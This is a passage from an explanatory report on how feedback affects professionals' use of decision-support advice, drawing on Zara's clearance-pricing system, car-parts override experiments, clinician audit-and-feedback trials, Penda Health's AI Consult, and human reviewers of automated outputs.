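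The study's main measure is adherence, so it concerns reliance. The logs record the final price but not how closely the manager looked at the recommendation.

### Pricing by the stock that is left

Twice a year, Zara sells off the season's remaining clothes over 10 to 12 weeks. Each week, one manager per country decides which prices to cut and by how much. Managers set prices by category, a set of similar garments with the same price, such as all the basic skirts on sale at €9.99. A price can't go back up during the sale. If two categories reach the same price, they merge for the rest of the sale, so the manager has one fewer price to set. The winter 2010 sale began with more than 200 categories of women's clothes.

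Before Zara had the software, managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales. It included an estimate of how long each category would take to sell out:

weeks until stock runs out = remaining stock / current weekly sales

Managers usually cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale, or if they wanted to merge two categories. They aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

This rule can reduce revenue. In an invented example, a manager has 1,000 skirts that were priced at €20 each during the season. At €8 she would sell 950 of them for €7,600, and at €12 she would sell 700 for €8,400. The rule favours €8 because that price sells nearly all the stock, but €12 brings in €800 more.

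The decision-support system forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue over the entire sale. Managers could enter a different price, and the system would recalculate its revenue forecast. Because managers' bonuses rose with revenue, Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without being told to.

### The pilot

*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes the system's first test. In Belgium, the system recommended prices for 12 groups of women's clothes, and staff priced the other 8 groups the old way. In Ireland, the system recommended prices for those 8 groups, and staff priced the 12 the old way. Staff in seven other western European countries priced everything the old way, which provided a baseline. Caro and Gallien date the test to early 2009, when Zara was clearing its autumn and winter 2008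 stock, although the later study dates it to summer 2008.

They judged the results by a measure that Zara calls Y:

Y = 100 × clearance revenue / value of the initial clearance stock at regular prices

In the pilot, clearance revenue included money from selling leftovers to wholesalers. Without such sales, the invented manager's skirts would score 42 at €12 (100 × 8,400 / 20,000) and 38 at €8.

The system raised Y by about 2.9 points. Y had historically averaged roughly 50, so revenue rose by 2.9 / 50, or 5.8%.

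The true gain could be somewhat smaller. The 5.8% leaves out one Irish group in which staff had often rejected the recommendations, and including it would reduce the figure to about 5.3%. The Irish result is also less convincing than the Belgian one. By the same calculation, Ireland's 8 groups did 2.3 points better than the baseline predicted in 2007, before the pilot, which is almost as much as the 2.6 points in the pilot. Belgium's 12 groups went from 1.7 points worse than predicted in 2007 to 2.7 points better in the pilot.

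The pilot also gives some evidence about engagement. Staff prepared prices the old way without seeing the recommendations, then discussed any differences. According to Caro and Gallien, these meetings focused at first on the system's forecasting errors. After it overestimated one Irish group's sales by 35%, staff lost confidence and used their own prices for that group in the following weeks. Turning the discussion to revenue took deliberate effort. Caro and Gallien also say the project led managers to find stronger arguments for their intuitions. This suggests a shared revenue goal can make people examine advice more closely, but it is an impression from the system's designers, who didn't measure it.

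### Which recommendations managers rejected

When Zara introduced the system more widely, managers followed its advice much less than the company had hoped. The table covers the winter 2010 sale, before Zara changed what managers saw on their screens.

| | Company-owned stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
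| Change in the chance of an override for each extra week of stock | +0.9 points | +1.0 point |
| Change in the chance of an override for each extra category in the group | +2.6 points | −1.5 points |

Managers often cut prices that the system had recommended leaving unchanged. The system's median recommendation was no cut, while the managers' median choice was a cut of about 20%.

The last two rows come from a regression that allows for differences between countries, product groups and weeks. Managers were more likely to override when stock would take longer to sell, as they would be if they were still using the old rule, and their overrides were also larger. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to the salience of stock figures, which the screen still displayed prominently.

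Managers may also have had good reasons to distrust the system's forecasts for slow-selling clothes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that they can't prove from company records which bias, if any, was responsible.

In countries with company-owned stores, managers overrode the system more often when they had more categories to price, and when they did override, they tended to merge categories faster than it recommended. In franchise countries, managers with more categories overrode slightly less often, perhaps because they left the extra work to the system, which would mean that some of their adherence came from giving the prices less thought.

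### Two changes to the screen

In summer 2011, Zara began displaying Y for each product group, calculated from the sale's revenue so far. In summer 2012, it added the same manager's Y for that group in the same week of the previous year, and the previous year's final figure.

Suppose the manager in our example has sold €5,000 worth of skirts after three weeks. After the first change, she would see only that her Y is 25, which could be good or bad for the third week of a sale. After the second change, she might also see that her Y was 22 by the same week last year and 40 at the end of the sale.

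Zara made each change for every country at once, so no group of managers went without. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another:

effect = (franchise adherence after − before) − (company-store adherence after − before)

In an invented example, if franchise adherence rose from 46% to 60% while company-store adherence rose from 61% to 65%, the estimated effect would be 14 − 4 = 10 percentage points.

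Managers of company-owned stores served as the comparison group because, unlike franchise managers, they had helped improve the interface, so the changes were less of an outside event for them. They had also begun to consider Y before it appeared on the screen, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*.

The comparison assumes that adherence in the two groups would have changed by the same amount if Zara had left the screen alone. Average adherence in both groups was roughly level until the second change, which partly supports this. But franchises started lower, so they had more room to improve and might have caught up anyway. The comparison also assumes that the changes had little effect on managers of company-owned stores. If the changes raised their adherence too, the estimate for franchises is too low.

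The first change had no significant effect on franchise adherence. The estimated rise was 1.1 points (95% interval roughly −3 to 5), after controlling for differences between countries, sales and product groups. After the second change, franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to company-owned stores (interval roughly 6 to 13), which closed most of the original gap between them.

Adherence at company-owned stores changed little. UCLA Anderson Review describes a slight increase. This could reflect practice, since adherence rose by about 1.3 points with each sale in which a manager had used the system. After allowing for practice, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that adherence at these stores fell by 2 points after the first change, with no clear difference after the second. Average adherence stayed below 70% after both changes.

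### Who changed most

Franchise managers varied widely around the average rise. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca divided managers into four equal groups by their adherence before each change and estimated the effect on the franchises in each group.

| Earlier adherence | Effect of the first change | Effect of the second change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +5.3 points (not significant) | +15.3 points |
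| Second quarter | −1.5 points (not significant) | +5.5 points |
| Third quarter | +1.0 point (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| Highest quarter | −16.1 points | −4.7 points |

IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* quotes the researchers as saying that the clearer feedback increased adherence among those who used to override most. The figures fit this, but regression to the mean would also raise unusually low adherence and lower unusually high adherence in the next sale, regardless of what the screen showed. The first change had no effect on average, yet adherence in the highest quarter fell 16 points afterwards, which looks like regression to the mean.

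Regression to the mean can't easily explain the average rise of 9.5 points across all franchises. But it is a reason to doubt that the second change had a particular effect on the most resistant managers or made the most compliant ones more critical.

### Did revenue rise?

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca plot each country's adherence against its Y for the winter sales of 2010 and 2013. Adherence and Y were both higher overall in 2013, and the franchises had moved closer to the company-owned stores. The researchers disguised the exact values of Y to protect Zara's data, so the plot doesn't show how much Y increased.

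Comparing results three years apart also can't separate the effect of the screen from better clothes, a stronger economy or improvements in how Zara distributed its stock. IESE Insight also reports that managers who overrode more often earned less revenue. Their overrides may have reduced revenue, or unpopular clothes may have led to both low revenue and more overrides.

In the pilot, staff followed the system's prices most of the time and revenue rose by 5.8%. As a rough estimate, if revenue rises in proportion to adherence, from 0 to 100%, a 9.5-point increase in adherence would add 0.095 × 5.8%, or about 0.55%. The true gain could well be larger, because managers would have chosen some of the recommended prices without the system, so the pilot's gain came from fewer changed prices than this estimate assumes. But even a gain of around 1% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year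 differences in sales.

### Why last year's figure might have mattered

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers couldn't make sense of Y until they had something to compare it with. They cite numeracy research that found people may ignore a number until they see a reference point. The old stock estimate had an obvious reference point, since managers could compare the run-out date with the end of the sale, but Y had none until 2012.

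They also consider whether the changes merely reminded franchise managers that the system existed. They reject this explanation because the first change should have been just as good a reminder. The argument is reasonable, though a second reminder can work where the first failed.

Other explanations are possible because managers saw the reference point only after a year of seeing Y, and they may have needed that year to get used to Y. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else that affected only franchises in 2012.

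Y may not have been entirely new to managers either. Caro and Gallien report that before the pilot, Zara's managers followed the average markdown closely and compared it across countries. The average markdown is 100 − Y, so a manager who knew hers was 58% could work out that her Y was 42. Franchise managers may have paid less attention to these figures, but the study doesn't establish that.

Last year's figure could also have worked as a target. A manager who sees 25 beside last year's 22 learns that she is doing well, and she may also want to stay ahead. Either effect could have raised adherence if managers believed that the system's prices would improve Y, but a target might work even for a manager who already understood Y.

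Giving professionals a reference point doesn't always change how they use advice. Seeing a formula's errors beside their own after every decision didn't make the hiring professionals rely on the formula more.

The second change, which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call an improvement in "interpretability", made the revenue figure easier to interpret but didn't make the system's reasoning any clearer. Explaining the reasoning could have a different effect. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that people may question recommendations more when they can see how an algorithm works, which would mean more engagement and possibly less reliance.

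### How close Zara came to impact feedback

Y on its own is outcome feedback, and adding last year's figure makes it a comparison over time. If the invented manager's Y rises from 40 to 42, the two extra points might come from following the system or from better skirts. She probably had the system last year too, so the figures don't compare a sale with advice to one without it.

Measuring the advice's impact would require estimating what her Y would have been this year if she had set the prices without the advice. If that estimate were 41, the advice would have added 1 point, although her screen shows a rise of 2.

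Zara had some of the data it needed to produce such a figure. In the pilot, staff recorded their own prices before they saw the system's, so the company could have counted how often the advice changed a price. Estimating the effect on revenue would have been harder, because shops can't charge two prices for the same skirt at the same time.

In one way, the revenue forecasts that managers already had were closer to impact feedback than Y was. A manager who entered her own price could see the revenue the system predicted for it and for the recommended price, and therefore the predicted cost of her override. Franchise managers could see this in 2010 but still rejected more than half of the recommendations, possibly because the predictions came from the same system they distrusted. In the pilot, its weekly sales forecasts were wrong by about 24% on average. Y came from actual sales, so managers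 had less reason to dispute it.

Y also covered a whole product group over several weeks. A manager might have accepted some recommendations and overridden others in that time, so she couldn't tell from the total which of her overrides had cost money.

The two groups of managers also worked under different conditions. Managers of company-owned stores had to use the system, though they could override it. They all set prices at Zara's headquarters in Spain, where they could see what their colleagues did. Franchise managers worked separately at their own companies and could ignore the system. A reference point may have mattered more to them because they had no colleagues nearby to compare results with. If so, adding a reference point might do little in a hospital department where doctors already discuss their results.

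Higher adherence among franchise managers doesn't establish that they engaged more with the advice. Some may have decided that the system was good for revenue and stopped looking closely, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that others may have had the recommended price in mind all along. The study doesn't report how many alternative prices managers tried before confirming one, which would have been a useful measure of engagement.

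### When overrides help: two experiments with car parts

Higher adherence helps a company only if the overrides it replaces were mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that this was usually true at Zara, though they accept that managers sometimes know about a trend or a special day that the system doesn't. Testing the argument would require choosing at random which overrides to carry out.

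Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied an American car-parts retailer whose merchants decide which products each shop stocks. A software tool flagged poorly selling products for removal, but the merchants rejected more than half of its suggestions, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer respected these overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random.

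Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are older, and overrides reduced profitability for those parts.

The researchers think merchants did better on new products because they had information that the tool lacked. Dealerships usually handle repairs while a car is under warranty, so an independent retailer has few sales from which to forecast demand for the car's parts. The manufacturers that supply the dealerships know more, and merchants told the researchers in interviews that they talk to these suppliers all the time.

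A merchant who calls a supplier before rejecting a suggestion has engaged with it, but the retailer's software would record only an override. The experiment didn't measure how often merchants made such calls, so it can't show whether checking made their overrides for new products profitable.

The experiment estimates what the merchants added to the tool, whereas impact feedback would show what the tool added to the merchants' decisions. The result would still be useful feedback for merchants if the retailer reported new and old products separately. If they saw only the overall loss of 5.77%, they might stop overriding the tool altogether and lose the gain on new products.

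A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that profitability was 4.92% higher when merchants could adjust the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used than when the algorithm worked alone. The results may differ partly because these merchants changed the algorithm's inputs, while those in the first experiment rejected its suggestions, but the experiments didn't test this explanation.

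The benefit was again concentrated in certain products. The *Web Appendix* by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele divides 17,476 products into ten equal bands by their profit before the experiment. The top two bands accounted for about 97% of the total benefit from merchants' adjustments. In two of the lower bands, adjustments clearly reduced profits.

The merchants didn't concentrate their adjustments in the same way. Among established products, they adjusted the forecasts for 82% of the more profitable half and 79% of the less profitable half. They made somewhat larger changes to the more profitable products, but the size of a change doesn't show how much thought went into it. Merchants who saw only the 4.92% would learn that their adjustments paid off on average. If they saw a separate figure for each half, they could also see that they might leave most of the less profitable products to the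 algorithm and spend the time on the others.

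## Performance reports to clinicians: trials, usage records and surveys

Doctors who get figures about their work often receive them in a separate report, which they may have to log in to read, whereas Zara's managers saw their revenue figure on the same screen where they set prices. These separate reports are part of audit and feedback, which means measuring a professional's practice and reporting the result to them, often beside a target or their peers' results. Researchers have tested audit and feedback in hundreds of randomised trials, so there is far more evidence about it than about any other kind of feedback to working professionals covered so far.

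Audit and feedback usually describes what a clinician did, whereas impact feedback estimates what advice contributed. For example, a hypothetical nursing-home doctor might read that 30% of her residents take an antipsychotic drug, compared with 25% for the typical doctor in her province. She could receive that figure without ever using a decision-support system. With impact feedback, she might read that a system's warnings had prevented about four falls among her residents this year.

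Most trials of audit and feedback measure whether practice changed. A few also record whether doctors opened the report, which measures engagement with the feedback, not with decision-support advice.

### The average effect on practice

The most thorough summary is *Audit and feedback*, a systematic review from the health research organisation Cochrane. The current version dates from 2026, but it reports the same figures as Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2025) and analyses studies only up to June 2020. It includes 292 randomised studies, mostly of doctors and mostly about prescribing or ordering tests.

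Across studies that compared feedback with no feedback, feedback increased how often professionals followed the desired practice by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from no change to a gain of 8.6 points, so about a quarter showed no improvement or a decline. The mean improvement, weighted toward larger studies, was 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2).

Along with feedback, clinicians received some education in 56% of the groups studied and reminders in 15%. Effects were larger when feedback came with more help of this kind, and when performance was poor to begin with.

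Feedback that aims to stop unnecessary care may have a similarly modest effect. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies and found an odds ratio of 0.82 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.00). If 20% of patients had been getting an unnecessary test, that share would fall to about 17%. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in new settings, was much wider. In the same example, the share could be anywhere from 11% to 26%, so a particular programme might increase unnecessary testing.

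The Cochrane review's averages describe professional practice, not engagement with feedback. The review included only studies that measured practice objectively, so counting how many doctors opened their reports would not have been enough. It covers engagement only as a feature of some programmes. Effects tended to be larger when somebody helped clinicians engage with the feedback, when the figures described an individual instead of a team, and when the feedback included a plan for improvement. They also tended to be larger when the feedback compared clinicians with top performers or a benchmark, but not when it compared them with the average of all their peers.

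Impact feedback has only some of these features. If a doctor reads that the advice gained her 6 diagnoses per 100 patients, she has a personal figure, but she can't tell whether 6 is good or what she should do differently. Zara's managers had a similar problem until they could compare their revenue figure with last year's.

Cochrane also found, contrary to the reviewers' expectations, that repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. This finding comes from comparing different studies, and researchers may have chosen to repeat feedback where the problem was harder to fix. It therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a hospital would weaken the effect by sending impact figures every month.

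### An Ontario trial of four report designs

In *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features* (2023), McCleary, Desveaux and colleagues compared four versions of a report for nursing-home doctors in Ontario, Canada. The report showed how often each doctor prescribed drugs that may increase residents' risk of falling, such as antipsychotics and benzodiazepines.

The researchers varied the benchmark and the way the report described risk. Some doctors saw their prescribing compared with that of the median doctor in Ontario, and others with that of the quarter of doctors who prescribed least. Each report also used either red graphics to show how many residents were at risk because they took these drugs, or green graphics to show how many were safe because they didn't. The researchers expected the tougher benchmark and the emphasis on risk to reduce prescribing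 most.

Doctors had to sign up for the reports, then log in and download them. Of 800 eligible doctors, 279 had signed up (35%). The researchers randomly assigned 267 of these to the four versions, keeping doctors who shared nursing homes in the same group. When the first report came out in December 2016, 76 of the 266 doctors in the analysis downloaded it (29%, or just under 10% of all eligible doctors). Two more reports followed in February and April 2017, but the published count covers only the December report, so more doctors may have seen one eventually.

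The groups did not differ significantly after six months. At the start, residents took about 1.1 to 1.3 drugs that act on the central nervous system, and they took about the same number at the end.

This says little about which design works best, because most of the doctors probably never saw the design they had been given. The trial compared everyone assigned to each version, including those who never opened it. If an unopened report has no effect, then

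average effect = share of doctors who opened the report × effect on those who opened it

The trial's 95% intervals allowed for a difference of up to 0.08 drugs per resident between two versions. Dividing this by 0.286, the share of doctors who downloaded the December report, gives a possible difference of 0.28 drugs per resident among those who opened it, about a quarter of the 1.1 drugs a typical resident took. One version could therefore have led its readers to prescribe much less than readers of another without the trial detecting it. The calculation is rough because it ignores the later reports and assumes that doctors who opened the first one had as many residents as the others.

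Comparing only the doctors who downloaded the report would have avoided this dilution and been fairly unbiased, since doctors presumably couldn't tell which version they had until they opened it. But each version had only 17 to 23 readers in December. When only 29% of doctors open the report, a trial needs about 12 times as many participants (1 / 0.286²) to detect a given effect on readers as it would if everyone opened it. The trial would have needed more than 3,000 doctors, and Ontario had 800.

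The doctors who signed up also had little room to improve. McCleary and colleagues call them "high achievers" because they already prescribed relatively few of these drugs.

Thirty-three doctors who had downloaded the report answered a questionnaire, and five gave interviews. The interviewed doctors who had received the version about safe residents found it hard to interpret. Several doctors questioned whether the benchmark was fair to them. One had unusually aggressive residents and so expected to prescribe more antipsychotics. Some said they paid less attention to their prescribing once they were close to the benchmark.

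Impact feedback based on recorded first answers could avoid the complaint about unfair comparisons, because it doesn't compare a doctor's patients with a colleague's. The doctor could still lose interest once the figure looked good enough.

The agency that produces the reports has since started emailing them to doctors as attachments. This fits the recommendation in CP-FIT, a theory of clinical feedback, to send feedback to people instead of making them fetch it. Doctors no longer need to log in to a website to read the reports, but they can ignore an attachment just as easily.

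### Doctors who did open their reports

In an earlier study of the same reporting programme, *Effectiveness of confidential reports to physicians on their prescribing of antipsychotic medications*, Ivers, Taljaard and colleagues (2020) compared doctors who looked at their figures with those who didn't. They followed 944 eligible nursing-home doctors after the first reports came out in September 2015. Of these, 210 had signed up in time for the first report, and 132 of the 210 (14% of all eligible doctors) looked at one or more reports during the study. The table leaves out 27 doctors who signed up too late for the first report.

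| | Never signed up | Signed up but never looked | Looked at a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 707 | 78 | 132 |
| Share of days residents were on antipsychotics, before the reports | 25.8% | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| The same share six months later | 24.9% | 24.9% | 23.2% |
| Change after adjusting for differences between doctors, homes and residents | −0.9 points | −1.4 points | −1.8 points |

Antipsychotic prescribing fell by 0.94 points more among doctors who looked at a report than among those who never signed up (95% interval 0.35 to 1.54). Ivers and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 14,000 fewer days on the drugs over six months.

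The report may not have caused this difference. Doctors who signed up but never looked at the figures still reduced their prescribing by about 0.47 points more than those who never signed up, which accounts for half of the 0.94-point gap. The other half is the difference between doctors who signed up and looked and those who signed up but didn't, and chance could explain it (95% interval −0.31 to 1.26). Doctors who signed up may already have wanted to prescribe fewer antipsychotics.

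Prescribing fell significantly in all three groups, although McCleary and colleagues later summarised the study as showing a fall only among doctors who had signed up and downloaded their report. Prescriptions for statins, which the researchers tracked because the reports were unlikely to affect them, also fell in all three groups, so part of the change was probably a general move towards prescribing fewer drugs.

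The same problem would affect an evaluation of voluntary impact reports. Doctors who open the report might already examine advice more carefully than those who don't. Comparing the two groups would then make the report seem to increase engagement even if it had no effect.

### What family doctors believe about feedback

In *The engagement equation*, Desveaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed family doctors in Ontario about performance feedback and received 206 usable responses. They define engagement as voluntarily opening the feedback and actively reviewing it, so their model covers engagement with reports, not with advice from software.

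The model links five beliefs. Each number in the table is a path coefficient, which estimates how many standard deviations higher a doctor scores on one belief if she scores one standard deviation higher on another.

| Belief | Meaning | Link to other beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Need for change | Something needs to improve | Value: 0.49 |
| Value | Feedback matters and offers a benefit | Usefulness: 0.51; responsibility: 0.22 |
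| Confidence | I am able to act on feedback | Usefulness: 0.33; responsibility: 0.03 (not significant) |
| Usefulness | Feedback will help me improve | Responsibility: 0.50 |
| Responsibility | It is my job to act on feedback | None (the model ends here) |

In this model, confidence matters because confident doctors find feedback more useful, and doctors who find it useful feel more responsible for acting on it. Multiplying the two coefficients (0.33 × 0.50) gives about 0.17, so a doctor one standard deviation more confident would feel about a sixth of a standard deviation more responsible.

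These figures can't show that one belief causes another, because the doctors answered every question in a single survey and nobody knows which belief came first. For example, the model predicts value from need for change alone, so the path coefficient is the same as the ordinary correlation between the two scores, 0.49. The coefficient would also be 0.49 if the researchers had reversed the arrow, so that valuing feedback made doctors notice a need for change.

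A third factor, such as conscientiousness or a tendency to agree with survey statements, could also produce these correlations by leading doctors to agree with all five kinds of statement. Testing the model would require changing one belief, for example by training a random half of the doctors to interpret their figures, and then recording how many in each half opened the next report. The survey didn't record whether doctors opened their reports. Its final measure is how responsible they felt for acting on them, and a doctor can feel responsible without reading the report.

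Desveaux and colleagues also used a statistical method to sort the 206 doctors into three groups based on confidence, usefulness and responsibility. There were 32 doctors with high scores on all three, 143 with middling scores, and 31 with low scores, especially for confidence. The low scores are low relative to this sample, which may be unusually keen on feedback. The researchers recruited partly by emailing doctors who had already registered for performance reports, and the respondents made up only about 1.4% of Ontario's family doctors.

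Of the nine doctors interviewed, five said they made little use of their reports because of the reports' limitations, and four found them useful despite those limitations. One of the five valued feedback as highly as anyone interviewed, with a score of 4.3 out of 5, but had the lowest confidence in acting on it, at 2.2. He complained that a figure for opioid prescribing was useless unless it identified the patients concerned.

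Some of the doctors who made little use of the reports said they learned nothing new from the figures. One already kept a list of his patients on opioids and could have predicted that he had more such patients than average. This objection should apply less to impact feedback, because a doctor's patient list doesn't show what she would have decided without advice. Another doctor suspected that the reports existed to save money. She might be equally suspicious of an impact figure from a hospital that wanted to justify buying the software.

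The doctors who found the reports useful said they used them to decide what to check next, such as the records of a particular group of patients. If impact feedback had the same effect, a doctor who learned that advice had helped little with chest pain might open its explanations for her next few patients with chest pain. The interviews are self-reports from four people, so they show only that some doctors say they look for more information in response to feedback.

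### Reports on how clinicians use decision support

Some of the evidence concerns feedback to clinicians who have a decision-support system. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005) reviewed 70 randomised trials of such systems, which significantly improved practice in 68% of the trials. It found direct experimental support for giving clinicians periodic feedback on their performance and for asking them to record why they rejected a recommendation.

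This is encouraging for impact feedback, but the review defined success as improved clinical practice, not as clinicians examining the advice. The strongest predictor of success was showing advice automatically as part of the clinician's normal work. Automatic display may well improve care, but clinicians no longer have to request the advice, so researchers can't use requests as a measure of engagement, and they have few other direct measures.

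High usage figures also don't necessarily mean that clinicians read the advice. *Priorities Wizard* (Sperl-Hillen, Rossom and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that 175 American clinics used to identify patients who would benefit from a change in treatment, such as a higher dose of a blood-pressure drug. Clinics used its output at 71% to 77% of the visits it was meant for. But the staff who show patients to the examination room, not the clinicians, open and print the recommendations with two clicks, then leave a copy on the door for the clinician to look at on the way in.

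After training, the system's developers send each clinic's managers and medical directors automatic reports on use, broken down by clinic and by clinician. Sperl-Hillen and colleagues say that in their experience these reports and the support of clinic leaders are the two things most needed to keep use high. This is an informed opinion, since they don't describe a trial that withheld the reports from some clinics. If they are right, the reports may work by making clinicians accountable, because the figures go to the clinicians' managers and don't cover whether the advice improved anyone's results. Use rates were similar with and without financial incentives, and the developers stopped offering them.

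The system does give clinicians a figure for potential benefit. For one fictitious patient with an 18.5% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, it estimates that giving up smoking would lower that risk by 10 percentage points. Like the revenue forecasts at Zara, this figure is a prediction about one decision. It could make a recommendation seem more worth reading, but it doesn't measure how much past recommendations have helped.

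Sperl-Hillen and colleagues also noticed that as the system covered more conditions and applied to more visits, clinicians and staff used it at a smaller share of those visits. This fits the idea that frequent advice becomes a burden, though the added recommendations may also have been less relevant.

Dutch general practitioners engaged far less with a system in which they had to open the advice themselves. They clicked on 4,119 of 126,158 notifications, or about 3% (Arts, Medlock and colleagues, 2018, *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system*). Each notification had a label of one to three words, and clicking it opened the recommendation and some background information. Clicks are therefore close to a direct measure of engagement, although a doctor who understood the label might not have needed to click.

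The system produced about 15 notifications per doctor each working day, and a typical doctor opened one roughly every two days. In a survey, doctors most often blamed this on a lack of time and the number of alerts. Many in a later focus group thought recommendations based only on a patient's age or sex were often irrelevant.

Doctors in the focus group also wanted feedback when they completed a recommended task. The system removed the task from the list, but they wanted it to change colour instead, or some other sign that they had done it correctly. This would confirm that they had followed the advice, but wouldn't estimate whether the advice had helped the patient. Arts and colleagues didn't test whether this feedback would make doctors open more notifications.

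At about ten opened recommendations a month, a doctor's monthly impact figure would be mostly noise.

### Penda Health's reports on responses to AI advice

Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi have used two versions of AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' notes. In the original version, clinicians had to ask for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, which seems to concern that version, found that use was recorded in 47% of visits eight months after the tool was introduced. Some clinicians avoided it because they felt confident about the patient's problem, as would be expected when advice has to be requested. They weren't necessarily overconfident, since many complaints in primary care are easy to treat.

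In January 2025, Penda gave half of its clinicians a new version that checked their notes automatically. Korom and colleagues report that in the first month these clinicians, despite having been trained, left red warnings unresolved only slightly less often than the control group, whose warnings the software recorded but did not display. Penda's staff reviewed the warnings and judged most of them good, so they began a campaign to make clinicians act on them. The campaign included the personal "left in red" rates and deciles, and many clinicians were surprised by how they ranked.

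The rate then fell substantially among clinicians with the tool, and the tool's effect on clinical errors grew. The personal figures might have contributed, but a lot else had changed.

| | First month (from 30 January) | Main study period (from 1 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the tool | Yes | Already completed |
| Repairs to slow software and changes to the warning thresholds | Under way | Completed |
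| Weekly coaching and advice from respected colleagues | No | Yes |
| Group discussions of cases where a warning had helped | No | Yes |
| Personal "left in red" rate and decile | No | Yes |
| Recognition for clinicians and clinics that used the tool well | No | Yes |

The control group lets Korom and colleagues rule out changes that affected every clinician, such as a different mix of patients in March. They can't use it to separate the effects of the items in the table, because clinicians with the tool got all of them and the control group got none. Clinicians may also have become better at using the tool with practice. To isolate the effect of the personal figures, Penda would have needed to give all clinicians with the tool the same coaching but send the figures to only a random selection of them.

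The group discussions may have been closer to impact feedback than the personal figures were. Clinical leaders picked real cases in which a clinician had changed a decision after a red warning, and explained how this had improved the patient's care. Clinicians couldn't judge how much the advice helped overall, because the discussions left out cases where a warning had been wrong or had made no difference.

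A falling "left in red" rate is also weak evidence that clinicians paid more attention to warnings. During the study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool received an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35%. If they had left 60% of these warnings unresolved throughout, their "left in red" rate would still have fallen from 27% (0.45 × 0.60) to 21% (0.35 × 0.60). Korom and colleagues take the decline in initial warnings as a sign that clinicians had learned from the tool. That would be a benefit, but it would not show that clinicians examined the advice they received more closely.

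Some red warnings were about missing information, such as a patient's vital signs. A clinician who had measured them but forgotten to write them down could clear the warning by completing the notes, without changing the patient's treatment.

Ranking clinicians is also a problem because some of the differences between them are due to chance. If every clinician had the same underlying rate of 25% and Penda calculated each rate from 100 visits, the standard error would be √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. The luckiest tenth of clinicians would have rates below about 19.5% and the unluckiest tenth above about 30.5%. The unluckiest tenth would be ranked in the bottom decile, but their next rates would probably be better even without coaching, because of regression to the mean.

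## What carries over to people who review automated outputs

Penda's clinicians made their own decisions, and the software commented on them. In other jobs, software produces a decision or a plan, and a person approves or rejects it. The impact figure then estimates what the reviewer added to the system's decisions, much as the car-parts experiment did for merchants who overrode a tool.

### How reviewing differs from taking advice

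Experiments that counted requests for advice don't transfer directly to reviewers, who already have the automated output in front of them. In Sieck and Arkes's study, students looked at an equation more often after an exercise on their overconfidence in their own predictions, probably because the exercise reduced that overconfidence. The same might happen with reviewers, who can overrate their ability to spot errors. Reviewers can also ask for other material, such as the patient record behind an automated summary, and the number of those requests would be a fair measure of engagement.

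Zara wanted higher adherence, but in review higher adherence isn't a sign of success, because a reviewer who approves everything unread has an adherence rate of 100%. In the forecasting experiments, feedback increased the use of bad advice. This is more worrying for reviewers than for professionals who receive advice, because a reviewer's job is to stop bad outputs.

Errors may also be rare for reviewers, who might see 50 correct outputs for each wrong one. The algorithm in the moving-dots experiments, by contrast, was wrong 30% of the time, and Sieck and Arkes's equation was wrong about a quarter of the time, so people had many chances to notice errors. If the effect of seeing an error fades as quickly as it did among Daschner's forecasters, it will be gone long before a reviewer sees the next one.

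Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people searching images for a target found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They also raised fewer false alarms and decided more quickly that nothing was there. People who expect to find nothing seem to need more evidence before they report something.

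The third difference is that reviewers may learn the correct answer late or never. Daschner's forecasters learned the real demand after each forecast, whereas a reviewer who approves a wrong output may never find out. The methods for estimating impact still work in principle. The reviewer could judge a sample of cases before seeing the system's output, or her employer could release a few randomly chosen outputs without review. Releasing outputs without review is feasible for a retailer's car parts but hardly for a hospital's prescriptions.

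### One reviewer, several possible reports

Suppose software has cleared 1,000 prescriptions as safe, but 20 are unsafe. A pharmacist reviews each one and can stop it by reversing the software's decision.

| | Pharmacist approves | Pharmacist reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 980 safe prescriptions | 965 | 15 |
| 20 unsafe prescriptions | 8 | 12 |

The hospital could tell her that the system is 98% accurate. This is true, but it would encourage her to approve prescriptions with little checking, since a check is worth less when it rarely finds an error. It would also make her review look pointless, because 977 of the 1,000 decisions are right after her review (965 + 12), 3 fewer than if she had approved everything.

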